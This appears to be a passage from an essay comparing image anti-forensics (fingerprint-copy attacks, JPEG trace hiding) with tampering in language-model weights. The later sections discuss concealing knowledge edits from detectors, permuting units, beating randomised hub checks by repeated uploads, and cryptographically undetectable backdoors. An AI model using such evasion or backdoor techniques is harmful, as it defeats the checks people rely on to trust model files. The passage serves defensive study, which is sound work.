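The victim takes new pictures to get a clean estimate of the camera's pattern, then measures how strongly the forgery and one of the published pictures each match it. Those two measurements predict how similar the forgery and the published picture should be. If the two pictures are much more similar than predicted, the forger used the published one.

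Goljan and colleagues tried this on six forgeries, using 669 innocent pictures to measure how much the similarity varies by chance. The stolen pictures stood out clearly when the forger had averaged 20 of them and less clearly with 100, as expected from the calculation. Detection was also weaker on a forgery in which overexposed sky filled more than a quarter of the frame, probably because fully white pixels carry no sensor pattern. If a forger puts the same stolen pattern on two pictures, the victim doesn't need to find the stolen pictures, because the two forgeries contain the same leftover noise.

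Li, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, weakened the test by spreading out this leftover noise. Their program divides the target picture into blocks and estimates the pattern for each block from a different random selection of stolen pictures, for example 10 out of 100. Each stolen picture then leaves its noise in only some blocks. In experiments with 2,900 pictures from four cameras, the forgeries still passed as pictures from the victim's camera, and the triangle test became much less reliable.

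### Attacks on one detector and attacks on all

All these methods are what Böhme and Kirchner call targeted attacks, which exploit a weakness in one detector that the forger knows. A universal attack would preserve enough properties of genuine pictures for the forgery to pass even tests the forger had never seen. Combining every known targeted attack would not produce a universal one, because the attacks interfere with each other. For example, a filter that hides resizing may disturb the colour pattern that another attack has restored.

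In theory, a universal attack succeeds completely when forged pictures have exactly the same statistical distribution as genuine ones, because no test could then do better than guessing. But nobody knows the full distribution of genuine photographs, so forgers and examiners both work with simplified models of it. Böhme and Kirchner therefore describe the contest as a competition for the best image model.

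Forgers can destroy many traces at once by heavily shrinking or compressing the picture, a crude but universal method. Honest people do the same every day, but a forger who does it can no longer claim that the file is the original. An insurer or a court can therefore defeat this method by asking for the camera's unprocessed file.

In *The Source Identification Game* (2013), Mauro Barni and Benedetta Tondi analyzed how the contest would end if both sides played as well as possible. An examiner must decide whether a file came from a known honest source while keeping false alarms very rare, and an attacker can change the file only by a limited amount. Barni and Tondi proved that, with enough data, the same test is best for the examiner whatever method the attacker uses. The test measures how far the mix of values in the file is from the honest source's mix. The attacker's best response is to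 make that distance as small as the limit allows.

Their later work gives the amount of change at which the attacker wins. Suppose a file contains only the values 0, 1 and 2:

```
Value                  0      1      2
Share, honest files    50%    30%    20%
Share, forged files    30%    30%    40%
```

The attacker can make the shares equal by changing half of the 2s to 0s. That moves 20% of the values by 2, an average change of 0.4 per value. If the attacker can change the file that much, no test based on these shares can distinguish the files. Otherwise, the examiner will succeed with a large enough file.

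This result offers a way to judge a detector without waiting years for someone to break it. But it assumes that both sides know the honest mix of values and that the examiner counts values without considering how they are arranged. Examiners have caught forgers by considering arrangement too, as when they moved from single brightness values to pairs.

### How well the lessons held

Concealment left new traces in every image contest described here. Digital cameras record only one colour at each pixel and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels, which leaves a regular pattern that editing disturbs. Böhme and Kirchner describe a method that restores this pattern. In a test on 1,000 pictures, it fooled the detector every time, but the restored pictures often scored higher than genuine ones. An examiner could therefore treat an unusually high score as suspicious.

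A new trace helps investigators only once they know to look for it. After 2014, the published JPEG detectors that Valenzise and colleagues tested could not find the improved forgeries, even if some trace remained. In *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition*, Schetinger, Iuliani and colleagues (2016) therefore treat the absence of evidence as no result. On their scale of forensic findings, a test can show that someone altered a picture but never that it is untouched.

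Concealing a forgery also tends to reduce a picture's quality, but this has helped examiners less than it first seemed it would. *The cost of JPEG compression anti-forensics* (2011) reports that a gentler version of the gap-filling method, adjusted to make the picture look better, did not completely hide the forgery. Three years later, the same researchers found that their improved attack reduced quality too little for automatic quality measures to reveal it. *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* also reports defeating existing detectors with a reasonable loss of quality.

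Detectors built around one known method have become less effective over time. An early program for hiding messages in JPEG files disguised the edges between blocks well enough to defeat one measure of blockiness, but a different measure exposed it easily. In 2012, Böhme and Kirchner found it somewhat reassuring that nobody had published an attack on detectors that use machine learning. *Current Status and Trends in Image Anti-Forensics Research* (Lu, Liu and Zhang, 2024) describes many attacks that fool such detectors with changes too small to see, and notes that detectors designed for one kind of forgery often fail on others. Many of the attacks also work poorly on detectors they were not built for. *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari, 2024) considers three families of methods for identifying cameras,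 based on sensor noise, deep learning and image statistics, and lists all three as vulnerable.

Böhme and Kirchner call the benefits of keeping forensic tests secret "temporary and highly uncertain", partly because independent experts must be able to examine any method that leads to a conviction. They are more hopeful about using many tests together. Popescu and Farid had predicted that this would make forgery steadily harder, but Böhme and Kirchner say researchers still have to measure how much harder.

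The most recent survey, *SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle which side is ahead. It reviewed 123 papers on counter-forensics across all kinds of digital evidence. Of these, 87 dealt with countermeasures and 36 only with attacks, but those counts only show where researchers put their effort. In the papers on pictures and other media, the survey found that forgers' methods and the responses to them were both still developing. In two of the studies it describes, researchers again replaced one camera's noise pattern with another's, and one of these studies found no harm to image quality.

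### The same contest over weights

Someone who tampers with a model has more freedom than someone who forges a picture, because many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers, while rearranging the pixels of a photograph destroys it. The feed-forward matrix that ROME edits in GPT-J takes its input from 16,384 internal units. Those units can be put in any order without changing the model's answers, as long as the rest of the block is changed to match, and the number of possible orders has about 62,000 digits.

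A photograph must be consistent with the scene and sensor that produced it, but a weight matrix has no scene to check it against. An edit that is harder to detect may even do less damage to the model, since AlphaEdit harms a model less than ROME does and also defeats EditScope. Published work also shows that an attacker can deliberately obscure the traces an edit leaves in the weights.

Defenders have a great advantage because an exact original often exists. When a checker subtracts the original's weights from the uploaded file's, any changes the attacker made to hide an edit show up as further differences, so hiding the edit can't help in a file that its uploader calls an exact copy.

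Concealment is more useful in a file that its uploader describes as fine-tuned, because the checker expects differences there, but it may leave new traces, as it did in pictures. If an attacker reordered a model's internal units, each column of the matrix would still closely resemble one column of the original, so a program could probably match them up and restore the order. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder units, so the new order would itself be a reason to investigate. More complicated rearrangements would be harder to undo, and nobody seems to have tested how often a checker could do so after a knowledge edit.

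Secret tests might suit a model hub better than a court, because a hub can investigate a file without first explaining why. But attackers can learn from repeated attempts. Suppose a hub has ten tests and can afford to run two, chosen at random, on each upload. An attacker has prepared a file that passes eight of the ten:

```
Chance of passing both tests             8/10 × 7/9   =  62%
Chance that one of three uploads passes  1 − 0.38³    =  95%
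```

The hub would do better to run every test on files that many people download, and to avoid telling uploaders which test they failed.

### Undetectable backdoors

One theoretical result seems to rule out any reliable test of weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir considered a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor and keep a secret key to it, which lets the trainer slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives the answer the trainer chooses. They proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, the customer may have no practical way to detect the backdoor.

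Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a component that changes the classifier's answer when small details of the input contain a valid signature. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. This guarantee assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. But it doesn't hold against people who have the weights, because they could find the component that checks signatures.

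Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer is a set of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution, so that they fall into evenly spaced bands along one secret direction, like the bars in the histogram of a compressed picture, but look like ordinary random numbers along every other. An examiner of JPEG files knows which coefficients to count, but here the checker would first have to find the secret direction. The proof assumes that no efficient program can do this, which follows from the presumed difficulty of certain problems about high-dimensional grids. Some existing encryption is based on related problems. The paper gives a similar construction for another simple network, under a different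 assumption.

These proofs compare a dishonestly trained model with the honest one that the customer might have received but never saw, so they don't show that tampering with a published base model is undetectable. If the honest model is already public, the checker can subtract its weights and find the altered numbers, however random they look.

The second construction also has to happen during training, because the trainer must choose the random layer before fitting the rest of the network to it. The proof covers networks much simpler than a language model. The backdoors respond only to specially prepared inputs, unlike a falsehood meant for the public.

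The theorem matters most when the maker of the base model is dishonest, because then there is no earlier clean version to subtract. The theorem shows that for some networks, even a complete examination of the weights can't prove that no backdoor exists. Anyone who claims that a test can certify any file of language-model weights as clean would need to explain why the same problem doesn't apply to that test.

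### Weight detectors and informed attackers

Few methods for finding edits have been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. The clearest exception is KSTER, which identifies the edited subject by comparing two models. Sun and colleagues, who developed KSTER, also built a disguise that pushes the true subject far down its list of candidates. They designed it to protect people whose data a company had removed, but it would work equally well for an attacker. Minder and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method, by mixing in web pages, and largely succeeded.

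Youssef and colleagues tested EditScope and row similarity only on editing methods designed for accuracy, not concealment. Each test still failed in at least one case, so both would probably do worse against someone trying to avoid detection.

Schneider and colleagues found no papers on forensic examination of AI systems among the 123 they reviewed, although their search ended in July 2024, before much of the research on detecting edits appeared. Böhme and Kirchner recommended in 2012 that anyone who proposes a new forensic method should also try to break it, as cryptographers do with new ciphers. For weights, an attack should count as successful only if the detector misses the file, the model still states the falsehood when users reword the question, and its scores on ordinary benchmarks stay about the same. Otherwise, an attacker could pass the test by erasing the edit or ruining the model.
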